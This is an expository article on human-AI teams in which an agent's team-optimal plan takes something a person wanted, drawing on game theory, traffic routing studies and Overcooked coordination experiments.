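# When an AI agent's best plan for the team conflicts with a person's own best move, and when the person sees the agent as a competitor

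## People and agents working towards a joint result

A human-agent team is at least one person and at least one AI system working on the same task towards a joint result. When designers build the system to maximize that result, its best plan will sometimes take away something a person on the team was about to do or collect. The person may then see the system as a rival, even when both would gain from the same outcome.

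In a simple computer game described in *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), a person and an AI player aim for a high team score by catching targets of different value that drift in straight lines across a circular arena. Each player clicks on a target to send an avatar towards it, and the target vanishes once somebody catches it. Suppose the person has clicked on the most valuable target and is halfway there, but the AI player can reach it sooner and still catch another one further on. The AI player takes the target, which raises the team score but leaves the person with nothing to catch on arrival.

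Mayer and colleagues counted events of this kind as "steals". The AI player with the most steals planned as if it were alone in the arena. When the arena held at most five targets, pairs with this player narrowly achieved the highest average team score. But participants preferred it in only 20% of its comparisons with other AI players.

AI researchers call such a player an agent. The essay *Multi-Agent Systems* describes the traditional model as a cycle: the agent acts, observes how the world changes, updates its beliefs and decides what to do next. Some agents decide by logical reasoning. Others, including those discussed here, choose the action they expect to score highest on an objective, a quantity the designer has specified. A team objective measures the whole team's result, such as total points or average travel time. The traditional model treats other people as part of the agent's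 surroundings, so the agent predicts a person's path much as it predicts the path of a drifting target. The person also has a goal, which may not match the team objective. A player in the arena might care about the team score and also want to catch a fair share of the targets.

Not every group of people and agents is a team. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) borrows from management research the idea that team members share at least one goal and depend on each other's work. It adds that a machine teammate must be able to act on its own authority, communicate, make its intentions clear and share its partner's understanding of the task. A self-driving car and the drivers around it are not a team by the standard in *Multi-Agent Systems*, because they have no overarching goal in common. Researchers dispute whether a machine can be a teammate at all, but a common goal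 and mutual dependence are enough to produce the clash in the arena.

### Two meanings of "local optimum"

A simplified version of the arena, with invented numbers, has three targets: A is worth 10 points, B is worth 6 and C is worth 8. The person can reach A or B but has time for only one. The agent has time for both A and C but cannot reach B. If the person takes A and the agent takes C, the team scores 18 and nobody catches B. If the person takes B and the agent takes both A and C, the team catches all three and scores 24. The 24-point plan is the global optimum, meaning the possible joint plan that scores highest on the team objective. Under this plan, the person scores 6 points instead of the 10 they would get by taking A.

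In optimisation, the mathematics of finding best solutions, a local optimum is a solution that no small change can improve. Many search methods stop at one. For instance, a hill-climbing method looking for a short route through a list of cities swaps the order of two cities, keeps the swap if the route gets shorter, and repeats until no swap helps. The final route may still be much longer than the shortest one. What counts as a small change depends on the searcher. The 18-point plan in the example is a local optimum for anyone who considers changing one player's move at a time. Sending the person to B gives 14 points, and sending the agent to A as well as C still gives 18, since only one player can catch A. Making both changes gives 24.

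"Local optimum" can also mean the plan that is best for one member's part of the work. The person's local optimum here is to take A, because 10 points is the most they can collect, whatever happens to the team total. The survey *Human-AI Symbiosis* (2021) notes that better individual performance does not always produce a better team, because the members' ways of working may be incompatible.

Choice A fits both descriptions, but they call for different responses. A player who wants the highest team score but has overlooked the double change needs only to see the 24-point plan. A player who wants points of their own can fully understand that plan and still prefer A, so explaining it again will achieve little.

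### How far the payoffs agree

Whether the 24-point plan hurts anybody depends on how points turn into payoffs. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, describe a range from pure common interest, where a gain for one party always comes with a gain for the others, to pure conflict, where it always comes with a loss for them. In the simplest case of common interest, a shared-interest task, every member receives the same payoff. If both players in the example earn the team total, the payoffs are as follows, with the person's first. When both go for A, the agent reaches it before the person.

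| | Agent goes for C only | Agent goes for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Person goes for A | 18, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Person goes for B | 14, 14 | 24, 24 |

No conflict of payoffs exists here. Any cell that is better for one player is better for the other by the same amount.

In a mixed-motive task the payoffs partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose that each player earns their own points plus half the team total:

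| | Agent goes for C only | Agent goes for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Person goes for A | 19, 17 | 9, 27 |
| Person goes for B | 13, 15 | 18, 30 |

Both players do better at the bottom right than if both went for A, so they have a reason to coordinate. But the person's best cell is the top left, which gives them 19, while the global optimum gives them 18. Although the difference is only one point, it creates a real conflict that no explanation can remove.

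In a zero-sum task one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, built such a task for an experiment in which people negotiated a job offer with an AI hiring manager. The points for salary were:

| Salary | $100,000 | $105,000 | $110,000 | $115,000 | $120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 6,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
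| Candidate | 0 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 6,000 |

Every column adds up to 6,000. The start date worked the same way, with 2,400 points to divide, so no change to the offer could leave both sides better off.

In another version of the task, Cohen and colleagues made the task mixed-motive by cutting the candidate's points for the earliest start date from 2,400 to 800 and scaling the points for later dates to match. They changed nothing else. A candidate who has secured 1 June and $110,000 might then agree to start on 1 August in return for $115,000. The candidate loses 800 points on the date and gains 1,500 on salary, while the manager gains 2,400 and loses 1,500. Both gain overall, whereas under the original points the same trade would have left the candidate 900 points worse off.

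Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the vast majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually creates more opportunities for cooperation, even if only between two players against the third. Counting possible games does not show how often each kind occurs in life, and Dafoe and colleagues state a belief about this without measuring it. The job negotiation does illustrate that a small change can be enough to make a situation no longer zero-sum.

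### Research at the two extremes

Much of the research on people and agents nevertheless assumes that the person's goal is either identical to the agent's or its exact opposite. Azaria criticised designers for commonly making this assumption in a 2022 position paper, *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented*. It lets them maximise the agent's score without modelling the person's goals separately, but the resulting agent cannot foresee how people will adapt to it. Azaria's example is a self-driving car that stops on a highway whenever it predicts that somebody is about to cross, and so tempts people to cross there.

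Azaria went further and claimed that almost no real interaction between people fits either extreme. Even spouses who share children and a home each care more about their own career and friendships than the other does. The claim is probably too strong for payoffs, since an experimenter can easily pay two players the same amount. It is more convincing for goals, because players who are paid equally may still want to be the one who catches the target.

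Some evidence shows how lopsided the research has been. Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keyword and counted citations. In papers on machine learning and reinforcement learning (training agents by reward), around 10–15% of multi-agent citations went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. Keywords are a rough proxy, and the count dates from 2020, when Dafoe and colleagues already saw the field turning towards fully cooperative games. In 2026, Cohen and colleagues described research on people and AI as centred on purely cooperative settings.

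Two other works of that year, *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) and *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), find a similar shortage of mixed-motive benchmarks, the standard tasks on which researchers compare agents. Both introduce an environment to fill the gap, so both benefit if the gap looks wide. Negotiation is also an exception to the shortage. Azaria points to Colored Trails, a 2004 game in which people and agents bargain with each other, and *Multi-Agent Systems* describes two more testbeds for bargaining. The criticism applies most strongly to tasks in which a person and an agent act side by side, as in the arena.

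### Joint activity and the Basic Compact

People in ordinary teams often accept the smaller share without complaint, and payoffs alone do not explain why. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, looked for an answer in how people coordinate. They extended the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to relay races, football coaching and road traffic. They say that in a joint activity the parties intend to work together and each one's actions depend on the others', so two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms are not playing a duet. The parties also need to be able to predict and redirect one another, and they need common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and maintain.

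Joint activity rests on a usually tacit agreement that Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. The participants accept that they may have to relax some of their own short-term goals so that longer-term goals can succeed. They also agree to correct misunderstandings and to give notice before they drop out. The longer-term goals may belong to the whole team, as in a relay race, or to each individual, as with drivers who all want to get home safely.

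Klein and colleagues illustrate the Compact with a convoy of two cars. Bob does not know the way home from a party, so Alice, who is going somewhere nearby, lets him follow her. During the convoy, Alice slows down and avoids a shorter but more complicated route. The arrangement is fragile if the two made it only through a friend. Bob may see Alice turn down several side streets, conclude that she is lost and leave the convoy, while Alice circles back to look for him.

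In both the convoy and the arena scene, somebody gives up a short-term goal and the joint result improves. Alice agreed to slow down in the convoy, but in the arena the agent imposed the sacrifice, and the person learned of it when the target disappeared.

Klein and colleagues hold that a machine can be a party to the Compact only if it understands and accepts the joint goals and its own role, signals when it cannot or will not carry on, and understands the same signals from others. In 2004 they judged that no existing or foreseeable automation could do this as fully as people do.

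One of their cases comes from a simulator study of airline pilots. A pilot programs altitude limits for a descent and then enters a late change of runway. The flight system accepts the new runway and deletes the limits. The only sign is that two indications vanish from the display. A human co-pilot would have known that the limits still applied. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what the system had done, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

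Part of the 2004 judgement is out of date. Klein and colleagues observed that route planners could not offer a traveller the least confusing route, because that depends on which landmarks the traveller knows. A language model can now ask the traveller which ones they know. The commitment to relax a goal is harder to apply to a machine. An agent that maximises the team objective has no separate goal to postpone, so it can make a concession only by accepting a lower score on that objective or by working to a different one.

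Azaria suggests an objective that could express such a concession. The agent maximises

β·u(A) + (1 − β)·u(H),

where u(A) is the agent's payoff, u(H) is the person's, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Azaria's reason for it is partly self-interested: people may return the favour, and the agent's predictions of them are often wrong. Let each player's payoff be their own points in the example. Taking A as well as C, and leaving B to the person, raises the agent's points by 10 and lowers the person's by 4. With β at one half, the agent maximises half the team total, and it takes A. It leaves A to the person only if 10β is less than 4(1 − β), which means that β must be below 2/7. The agent would have to count the person's points at more than two and a half times its own.

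Such a weight can make an agent more considerate, but it is not a compact, because the designer sets β and the person may not know it exists.

### Three sources of the clash

When an agent takes what a person was heading for, it may be because their goals differ. The person wants points of their own while the agent maximises the team's points, so their best plans differ. The mixed-motive table covers this situation, in which the two sides can bargain or change the payoffs but cannot remove the conflict by reasoning.

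The cause may also be that the agent can search more thoroughly than the person. Both want the same team total, but the person considers one change at a time or looks only a few steps ahead (a short planning horizon), while the agent compares whole plans. The person sees a good 18-point plan that the agent seems to be spoiling. They would have no reason to object if they could see the 24-point plan and believed it would work.

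Finally, the two may conflict over a resource that only one member can use at a time, such as a target, a turn, a tool or a path. Two players with the same goal and equal foresight can still both set off for A if neither knows what the other intends. Scarcity also makes the other two causes of conflict stronger. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) describes competition as arising when people or agents try to improve their own performance or obtain resources, even at the expense of the collective result. Mayer and colleagues allowed at most five targets in the arena in one condition and at most fifteen in another. Steals made participants less likely to choose an agent when targets were few, but they found no clear evidence of this effect when targets were plentiful.

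To the person, all of these look the same, and a single incident can combine them. In Mayer and colleagues' game, the stated aim was a high team score, and cross-hairs on the screen marked which target each player was pursuing. Neither a conflict in the official goal nor ignorance of the agent's next move can easily explain the dislike of steals. But the screen also displayed each player's individual score next to the team's, which gave participants a second thing to care about.

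## How the best result for the team can cost one member

A person who loses a target to an agent may have lost something they cared about, or may only seem to have. To distinguish these cases, we define a plan as a pair of actions, a_h for the person and a_r for the agent. The agent looks for the plan that maximises the team objective, J(a_h, a_r), while the person cares about a quantity of their own, u_h(a_h, a_r).

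### A test for real conflict

The best plan for the team really conflicts with the person's interests if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The person could do better by changing only their own action while the agent keeps to its part. In game theory, the person's action is then not their best reply.
- Some other feasible plan, perhaps one in which the agent acts differently, would leave the person better off.

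Whenever the best-reply condition holds, the better-plan condition holds too, because changing the person's action already produces another plan. The reverse is not true. Suppose that the agent has time to collect either item A or item B, and the person has time for either A or C. A is worth 10 points, B is worth 3 and C is worth 4. If both go for A, the agent gets there first. The two plans worth considering are:

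| | Person's points | Agent's points | Team total | Half the team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes A, person takes C | 4 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Agent takes B, person takes A | 10 | 3 | 13 | 6.5 |

The team does best when the agent takes A. The person's best reply is then C, which earns them 4 points, since going for A would earn them nothing. If the agent took B instead, the person would get 10 points, so under the team's best plan the team gains one point and the person loses six. The agent can carry out this plan without the person's consent because C is the person's best reply to A. When the best-reply condition holds, by contrast, the person can spoil the plan by choosing their own best move.

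Now suppose the person and the agent each earn half the team total and care only about their own earnings. The person earns 7 when the agent takes A and 6.5 when it does not. The person gains by letting the agent take A, so their interests don't actually conflict.

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) shows that any two-player game splits into a part that pays both players the same and a zero-sum part. In the example, the equal part gives each player half the team total. When the agent takes A, each gets 7 points from the equal part, and the zero-sum part moves 3 points from the person to the agent. When the agent takes B, each gets 6.5, and 3.5 points move from the agent to the person. Sharing the total equally removes these transfers. According to *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016), a game is one of common interest exactly when its zero-sum part is zero. But a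 transfer does not always create a conflict over plans. A flat bonus of 5 points for the person under either plan would make the payoffs unequal without changing which plan anyone prefers.

Equal pay removes the conflict only if the person cares about nothing but pay. If they also value each point of their own at k points of pay, taking C is worth 7 + 4k to them and taking A is worth 6.5 + 10k. They prefer A once k exceeds 1/12, so even a mild wish to collect the item themselves is enough to make the apparent conflict real.

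*Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Mutual cooperation produces the highest total, but either player could earn more by defecting while the other cooperates. The best joint plan is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, a plan from which no player can gain by changing only their own action.

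In the stag hunt, another game that Mu and colleagues describe, each player gets 5, the highest possible payoff, if both cooperate. Neither condition holds, so the players' interests don't conflict. But a player who expects the other to defect will defect too, because defecting then yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. People can abandon a plan that is in their own interest if they do not trust the others to follow it.

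### Changing what the agent maximises

Azaria's weighted objective can be written as J + w·u_h, where u_h is the person's points and w is the extra weight on them. Taking A then scores 14 + 4w and leaving it scores 13 + 10w, so the agent leaves A to the person once w exceeds 1/6. In general, w must exceed the team's loss divided by the person's gain. In the three-target arena example, that threshold is 1.5. The same weight can therefore lead an agent to leave a target to the person in one situation but not in another.

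The designer can also change how the agent combines the payoffs. The lecture slides *Price of Anarchy* (2014) distinguish a utilitarian objective, which adds everybody's payoffs together, from an egalitarian one, which depends only on whoever is worst off. Another candidate is the Nash product, which multiplies the payoffs and so penalises any plan that leaves somebody with almost nothing. In the two examples they give:

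| | Person, agent | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items: agent takes A | 4, 10 | 14 | 4 | 40 |
| Items: agent leaves A | 10, 3 | 13 | 3 | 30 |
| Arena: agent takes A and C | 6, 18 | 24 | 6 | 108 |
| Arena: agent leaves A | 10, 8 | 18 | 8 | 80 |

In the item example, taking A is the agent's best choice under all of these objectives. It is best under the minimum because the agent would be the worst-off party if it took B. In the arena, leaving A to the person is best under the minimum, but not under the sum or the product. If target B were worth 4 points instead of 6, leaving A would also give the higher product, 80 against 72.

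The choice of units can also change which plan has the higher sum. If the designer counted each of the person's points in the item example as two, leaving A would have the higher sum, by 23 to 18. Taking A would still have the higher product, since doubling one party's payoffs doubles the product for every plan.

The minimum and the product both count the agent's points as somebody's welfare. That makes sense if the agent collects them for another person. If its points matter only through the team total, there is little reason to protect the agent from being worst off. If the minimum covered only people, the agent would always leave A to the person here, who is the only human on the team.

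### Pigou's two roads

The person in the item example cannot stop the agent, but drivers can ignore a recommended route, so traffic is a harder problem for a planner. The economist Arthur Pigou described a simple case in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a railway station. The wide road always takes one hour, and the narrow road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it.

If the drivers choose for themselves, they all take the narrow road, because it is never slower than the wide one. It then takes a full hour. A planner who sends a fraction x of them along the narrow road and the rest along the wide one achieves an average time of

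x·x + (1 − x)·1 = 1 − x + x².

The average travel time is lowest, at 45 minutes, when x is 1/2. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and the other half take 60.

Nobody's drive takes longer than it did when everyone chose selfishly. But the drivers on the wide road take twice as long as the others, and any one of them could save about half an hour by switching, so both conditions for a real conflict hold. If they all switch, everyone's drive will take an hour again.

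The planner leaves these drivers no worse off than the selfish outcome, but they lose 30 minutes compared with a plan that swaps them with the drivers on the narrow road. The better-plan condition is met whenever any such alternative exists, so it holds for almost every contested resource. It is more informative to ask how much the person loses, compared with what, and how much the team gains in return.

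A payment can remove the temptation to switch. At the best split, a driver who joins the narrow road spends half an hour on it and delays the other drivers by another half-hour in total. A toll on that road worth 30 minutes of a driver's time would make the two roads equally attractive. *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a refundable toll to get drivers to follow a planner's routes.

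*Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks* (Yang, Lei and Zhu, 2024) looks for route advice that drivers have their own reasons to follow. Commercial services commonly recommend the route that is best for the individual user. *Impact of stakeholder cooperation for centralized route guidance* (Calvert, van den Burg and Taale, 2025) warns that this can work against guidance designed for the whole network.

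### Whether drivers accept the detour

*Achieving social routing via navigation apps* (Vosough and Roncoli, 2024) reviews studies of whether drivers will take a longer route to help others. In one, van Essen and colleagues followed 28 commuters in the Dutch city of Enschede for five weeks. Before the morning drive, an app recommended a detour to relieve congestion on two working days a week and the commuter's usual route on the others.

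The commuters took the detour 31% of the time when the app recommended it. Some of those trips may have had nothing to do with the advice, since the commuters also left their usual route 12% of the time when the app recommended staying on it. In a separate survey, 211 respondents accepted the detour in 57% of comparable hypothetical choices.

Only 3 of the 13 commuters who gave reasons for refusing said that the detour took too long. Others saw no heavy traffic on their usual route or doubted that one driver could make a difference. Their doubt was reasonable, because the other drivers in the city did not change their behaviour and the commuters could see no benefit from taking the detour. None chose the answer that they did not want to help, but people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually willing to help, or reluctant to admit that they are not.

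The length of a detour mattered more in surveys than in real driving. Vosough and Roncoli report a survey by Mariotte and colleagues in which 80% of people accepted a detour that added 10% to the journey. Acceptance fell almost in a straight line as the detour grew, with a sharper drop beyond 30%. In driving data from the United States, van Essen and colleagues found 42% compliance when the difference in travel time was small and 39% when it was large. The Enschede experiment found no effect of length either, but its detours added only 2 to 7 minutes and it had too few participants to rule one out.

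The evidence on rewards is also mixed. Van Essen and colleagues suspected that rewards add little, because a laboratory study that offered drivers points had found compliance of only 21–28%, but this compares different studies with different participants. Vosough and Roncoli tested rewards directly in Amsterdam and Helsinki. Their survey respondents imagined a 20-minute trip and chose the longest delay they would accept, up to 8 minutes, to protect residential areas, improve safety or reduce emissions. Some messages described only the benefits, while others added the share of drivers who had complied or offered a monetary reward. Respondents accepted longer delays when offered a reward, whatever the goal. Here too, what people said they would do differed significantly from what they did on the road.

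People may also respond differently when they expect to share in the benefit. Szep, van den Berg and colleagues (2023), in *Give and take*, asked commuters whether they would join a scheme that sent them on a slower route on 2 or 4 days out of 10, adding 3 or 7 minutes each time. Their participation would save 40 or 75 minutes across the network, so even the largest personal loss, 28 minutes, was less than the smallest total saving. One version of the scheme was presented as a sacrifice for others, and the other as also reducing participants' own travel times overall.

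The sacrifice appealed to people who placed great moral importance on care, and the collective version appealed to those who placed it on fairness. Szep and colleagues tentatively suggest that the collective version would be harder to set up but more likely to last. They measured intentions to join a hypothetical scheme, so this still needs to be tested on real roads. On Pigou's roads, drivers who took turns would each average 45 minutes instead of 60, but a driver assigned the wide road could still save half an hour that morning by breaking the agreement.

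### Mixing individual preferences into the team's reward

Individual preferences do not always reduce the team's result. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of software agents to maximise

α·R_team + (1 − α)·R_own,

where R_team is the reward for the shared task, R_own is the reward for following the agent's own preference, and the mixing factor α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the agent is completely selfless. Mu and colleagues report that most work on motivating agents to cooperate adds a weighted term of some kind to each agent's reward, such as a penalty for unequal results, but that few studies compare the different terms.

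Durugkar and colleagues worked out how large α must be for the best team plan to be a Nash equilibrium. Let g be what a player gains for themselves by departing from the plan, and L be what the team loses. The plan is stable if, for every player and every possible departure,

α > g / (g + L).

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who defects gains 1, while the team total falls from 6 to 4. If R_team is that total, α must exceed 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3, to remove the incentive to defect. Players can therefore care a good deal about themselves and still have no reason to abandon the best joint plan.

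This analysis gives no reason to expect selfishness to improve the result, but it did in two experiments by Durugkar and colleagues. In one, four predators, each with its own preferred way of moving, had to surround a prey on a 10-by-10 grid. The best mix they found had α between 0.09 and 0.35, and the predators caught the prey in 17.68 steps on average, less than half as many as with the strongest baseline. In the other, four agents each played one note at a time and earned rewards for forming valid chords without repeating themselves. Mixing factors between 0.49 and 0.98 gave results more than three times as good as complete selflessness.

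A plausible explanation is that the preferences contained useful knowledge. Three of the four ways of moving could already catch the prey, so rewarding a predator for keeping to one of them gave it a workable strategy from the start. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the fourth way was to move at random, and teams that included it still did better with some weight on preferences than with complete selflessness, though they did worse overall. Durugkar and colleagues do not resolve the gap between their theory and their results. Picking the best mixes from searches of 34 and 29 runs also tends to exaggerate their advantage, but averages over repeated runs showed the same pattern.

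These preferences were about how to do the task. All the predators earned the same for a capture, so the experiments provide little evidence about a person who wants item A for themselves. They are more relevant to a person with a practised way of working. An agent might do well to accommodate that way of working even if only the team total matters.

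## What limited human capacity does to a shared plan

A person and an agent who both care only about the team total can still get in each other's way, because they may not find the same plan. For example, the player in the three-target arena settles for 18 points without seeing the 24-point plan.

The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term bounded rationality for the way people decide with limited time, attention and memory. Comparing every possible plan soon exceeds those limits. If each step offers three options, there are 9 possible plans for two steps and 59,049 for ten. Simon thought people satisfice instead, meaning they take the first option that is good enough rather than search for the best. This can save a lot of effort with a result almost as good, but a person may stop looking before they reach the plan that an agent has found.

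### Looking one step ahead or two

Suppose a person and a robot are carrying a sofa out of a building and have time for two moves. They earn points for progress, and both want as many as possible. If they go straight down the corridor, the sofa jams at the corner. If they tilt it first, they make less progress on the first move but can then get around the corner.

| First move | Points now | Points from the second move | Total |
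|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Tilt the sofa | 4 | 8 | 12 |

A person who plans one step ahead sees 6 points for pushing the sofa straight ahead and 4 for the alternative, so they push. The robot plans two steps ahead, compares totals of 7 and 12, and holds the sofa back. Neither can move it alone, so to the person the robot appears to be obstructing a move that plainly earns more. If the person wins the struggle, they collect their 6 points and never find out that the alternative would have earned 8 on the second step.

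The person doesn't need to calculate the second move exactly to agree with the agent. If they value each later point at a fraction d of a point now, they prefer to tilt the sofa when 4 + 8d exceeds 6 + d. This happens when d is above 2/7, so even a vague sense that the corner matters could be enough.

A satisficer can miss the better plan even when looking two steps ahead. Someone who would be content with 7 points and first thinks of going straight ahead has no reason to consider tilting. The same person would accept the 12-point plan if the agent proposed it before they had settled on anything.

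### Rugged landscapes

Management researchers study this kind of search with NK landscapes, a family of models from evolutionary biology. A plan consists of N yes-or-no choices, and its value is the average of their contributions. Each choice's contribution depends on that choice and on K of the others.

Each plan is a point on the landscape, its height is the plan's value, and local optima are peaks. When K is 0, the choices don't affect each other's contributions, so someone who improves one choice at a time always reaches the highest peak. As K grows, a change that improves one contribution may reduce others, and the landscape has more local peaks. At the maximum, K = N − 1, changing one choice alters every contribution, so neighbouring plans have unrelated values. Each plan then has a 1 in N + 1 chance of being higher than its N neighbours. With ten choices, there are 1,024 plans and,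 on average, about 93 local peaks.

Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *Modelling AI-Human Collaboration as a Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used this framework to simulate an optimising AI working with a satisficing human. No people took part. Each side fills in its own list of choices with 1s and 0s, and sets each new choice according to an average of earlier ones. The AI weights the earlier choices equally, while the simulated human gives more weight to recent ones. If the last five choices were 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, the equal average is 0.6 and the AI chooses 1. Weights of 1 to 5, rising towards the most recent, give 0.4, so the human chooses 0. (The formula in the paper puts the largest weight on the oldest choice, presumably by mistake.)

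Sen and Jakkaraju varied how long the AI's list was compared with the human's, how many earlier choices each side took into account, and who searched first. They also varied C, the number of choices that the second searcher took over from the first. The main results were:

- When the two worked separately, their joint score was highest if the AI's list was about five times as long as the human's and the human's task was comparatively simple.
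- When the AI went first, the pairing again worked best with a moderately long AI list. The benefit shrank as the human had to take over more of the AI's choices.
- The highest scores of all came when a human who had done well went first and the AI continued from there.
- When the human had done badly, an AI that then chose at random did slightly better than one that kept to its averaging rule.

Sen and Jakkaraju conclude that organisations should question the common practice of letting AI generate options for people to choose from. Their model gives only weak support for this advice. It scores each list by its share of 1s, so a 1 is better than a 0 whatever the other choices are. The landscape therefore has a single peak, and K affects only the two sides' rules for choosing.

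The results about order follow almost directly from those rules. Equal averaging copies the majority, so a list continues with whichever digit, 1 or 0, is more common at its start. With random choices, about half of the 0s that follow a mostly-0 start would be 1s. The simulation illustrates how the quality of a person's work can carry over into what an agent builds on it. But it doesn't show when the pairing would feel like competition, because the two sides never want the same item or block each other's choices.

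### Agents that plan for the wrong partner

The robot's 12-point plan works only if the person does their half of the second move. An agent can search thoroughly and still choose badly if it assumes its partner will always play their part perfectly.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why assuming that the other player will play perfectly is more dangerous in a shared-interest task than in a zero-sum one. If an agent has prepared for perfect play, an opponent's mistake can only help it. In the paper's zero-sum example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the shared-interest example, the agent expects 8 points and gets 1, the worst possible result, because its partner does not make the matching move.

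The idea was tested in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it, and the team earns 20 points per soup. In one situation, a soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. The agent is better placed to deliver soup and the person to load onions, so the best joint plan assigns those jobs. But the person is already heading for a dish. If the agent also goes for one, both are trying to serve the same soup and nobody is filling the other pot.

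Carroll and colleagues compared three types of agent. The first type learned through self-play, practising with copies of itself. The second trained in a small population of agents, and the third trained with a model that imitated recorded human games. Sixty people recruited online each played in five kitchens with one type of agent.

The agents trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. Overall, they did significantly better than the self-play agents (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agents (p < 0.01). This analysis left out 41 games, many because people seemed to be testing the agent, for instance by getting in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

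How the agents failed is more relevant to perceived competition than their scores. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents often kept moving in one direction and colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen with two pots, they used only one, and waited there for soup while the person was filling the other. Carroll and colleagues report these as informal impressions. This kind of obstruction differs from the robot's with the sofa. The two directions round the ring were equally good, so the team gained nothing when the agent didn't yield.

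Planning with a model of the person can still fail. In simulations, a planning agent with an exact model of its partner did well, but one with a slightly wrong model often got stuck in loops and earned little or no reward. One planner looked only three deliveries ahead, and planning took so much computation that Carroll and colleagues could run planning agents in only two of the five kitchens.

### Training with less than perfect partners

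Collecting human games is expensive, so Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent without them. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new agent with all 96 saved versions as partners, a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. The partners varied in habits because they were trained separately, and in skill because they were saved at different stages.

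In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents and earned 10 cents for every soup delivered. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with self-play, population-trained or human-model agents. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others.

Strouse and colleagues found that removing unskilled partners from an agent's training, so that it practiced only with fully trained ones, cut its average deliveries with a model of a human player from 10.6 to 4.7. When the agent was tested with completely untrained partners, the same change cut deliveries from 8.6 to 1.0. Training only with skilled partners had apparently left the agent unable to work with less capable ones.

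Participants preferred the human-model agent to the population-trained one even though the number of soups delivered with each did not differ significantly, so deliveries did not fully explain what people wanted from a partner. One participant liked partners who would accept tomatoes and dishes from them, because the participant moved more slowly than the agent. Passing items let this person work within their own limits, but it only helped if the agent took them.

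Training with partners of varied skill does not prepare an agent for a partner with different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, in which a person wants to make tomato soup and picks up only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent shared the person's reward for finished soups but added onions anyway, and the team produced mixed soups that were worth nothing.

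### Measuring reliance on each other

A team can score well even if the agent ignores its partner, because the person may work around the agent or one player may do most of the job. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) therefore measured interdependence in *Who is Helping Whom?*, meaning how often one player's action enables an action by the other. If a person puts an onion on a counter and the agent picks it up, the two actions form an interdependent pair. The pair is constructive if the onion ends up in a soup and the players don't just pass it back and forth.

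They recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot study, and paired them with four types of agent. In the first kitchen, each player could make soup alone, but passing onions across a counter was more efficient. In the second, the players had to cooperate to make soup. Each cell below gives the result for the first kitchen, then the second. FCP is Fictitious Co-Play, HSP is the method proposed in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, and MEP and COLE are two other methods that train an agent with varied partners.

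| Agent | Average score | Constructive pairs of actions | Person's attempts the agent did not take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2, 56.9 | 1.9, 11.4 | 70%, 38% |
| MEP | 50.0, 44.1 | 0.9, 8.7 | 82%, 40% |
| HSP | 41.1, 60.6 | 1.4, 12.1 | 81%, 41% |
| FCP | 22.6, 35.3 | 1.0, 7.1 | 98%, 37% |

When cooperation was optional, the agents did not respond to at least 70% of people's attempts to cooperate. The team score was also only weakly correlated with how much the players relied on each other (0.19, compared with 0.81 when cooperation was necessary). COLE's average score was higher in the kitchen where it cooperated less.

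The percentages may be too low because the measure counts any onion placed on the counter as an attempt to cooperate, even if the person only wanted to put it down. A more controlled test used a scripted partner that always passed onions across the counter. COLE and MEP picked up few of them and scored 36 and 43, while HSP and FCP picked up none and scored zero. The low percentages with people were therefore probably not just a result of how the measure counts attempts.

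Biswas and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for constructive pairs during training. The agents formed more of these pairs and scored similarly on the task itself. This experiment was preliminary and did not involve people.

### Partners who adapt

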